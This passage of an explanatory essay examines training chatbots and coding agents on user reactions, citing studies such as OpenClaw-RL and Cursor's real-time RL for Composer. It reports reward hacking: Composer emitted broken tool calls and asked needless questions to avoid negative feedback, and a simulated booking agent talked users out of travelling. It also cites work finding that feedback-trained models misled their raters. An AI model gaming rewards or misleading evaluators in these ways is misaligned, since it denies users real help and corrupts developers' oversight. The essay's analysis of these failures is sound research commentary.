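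The evidence is much stronger for the planted errors than for the real conversations. Another language model checked each answer against the feedback to decide whether it was fixed, which favors the version that had seen the feedback. Its decisions agreed well with a human check for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the kappa was only 0.24 for real conversations. Still, a judge that misses real corrections would also be a poor filter, so Jin and colleagues' reward model may have discarded some of the most useful rewrites along with the harmful ones.

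Filtering may matter less if the learning method can ignore irrelevant messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. When the user asked for an email and then asked what 27 × 4 is, the method computed an advantage close to zero for every part of the email, and the policy hardly changed.

### Training while people work

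Most of these studies use old conversations. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a personal assistant while somebody is using it, drawing on repeated questions, corrections and explicit feedback. The system uses the person's reply to score the assistant's last action, and extracts any guidance the reply gives on improving it.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already trains its AI agent, Composer, on users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version of the model, collects users' responses as reward and trains the next version on them. According to a summary by daily.dev, this cycle takes five hours, and users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are the company's own results, and they measure much the same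 behaviour that the training rewards.

Composer also learned to avoid bad reactions without doing better work. It produced broken tool calls (commands to other software), which avoided negative rewards, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since users can't reject an edit it hasn't made. The simulated booking agent that talked people out of travelling had avoided bad reactions in a similar way.

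Frequent retraining on fresh reactions gives developers a chance to notice such tricks and correct the reward. It also requires users to be there all the time, and they encounter the tricks first.

### How users differ from a robot's owner

Unlike the plant-watering robot, which has one owner to learn from, a chatbot has millions of users who want different things. In a sample of WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. A single policy trained on everyone's reactions will tend to serve the first group. But training on 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten, probably because one person's odd habits matter less in a larger group. A liking for flattery doesn't average out this way if most users share it.

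A chatbot almost always has somebody to talk to, unlike the robot, which has to act when its owner is out. The chatbot's users are absent during training, when the program scores answers that nobody will read. If the developers then release a model that no longer learns, it can't lose a habit because one user stops responding. But the end of a conversation is as hard to interpret as an owner's silence, since a user may leave when she has her answer or when she has given up on getting one.

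Written reactions avoid some of the problems of facial expressions. Users can name the mistake in a written complaint, and the complaint usually concerns the latest answer, which makes credit assignment easier, though Liu and colleagues note that people sometimes return to an earlier one. But people choose their words more deliberately than their expressions. Users who praise a chatbot for answering a forbidden question may be trying to get more such answers, which would make their praise more like a trainer's key press than a spontaneous smile.

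The most serious difference is that chatbot users may be unable to judge what they are reacting to. The owner can see whether the fern is wilting, but someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together doesn't know the answer, so her thanks show only that it sounded right. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. Programmers can react again after they run the code, and Cursor's count of the edits that users keep may capture some of those later reactions. A user who acts on bad medical advice may never connect the result with the chatbot, and even if she does, her thumbs-up is already in the training data.
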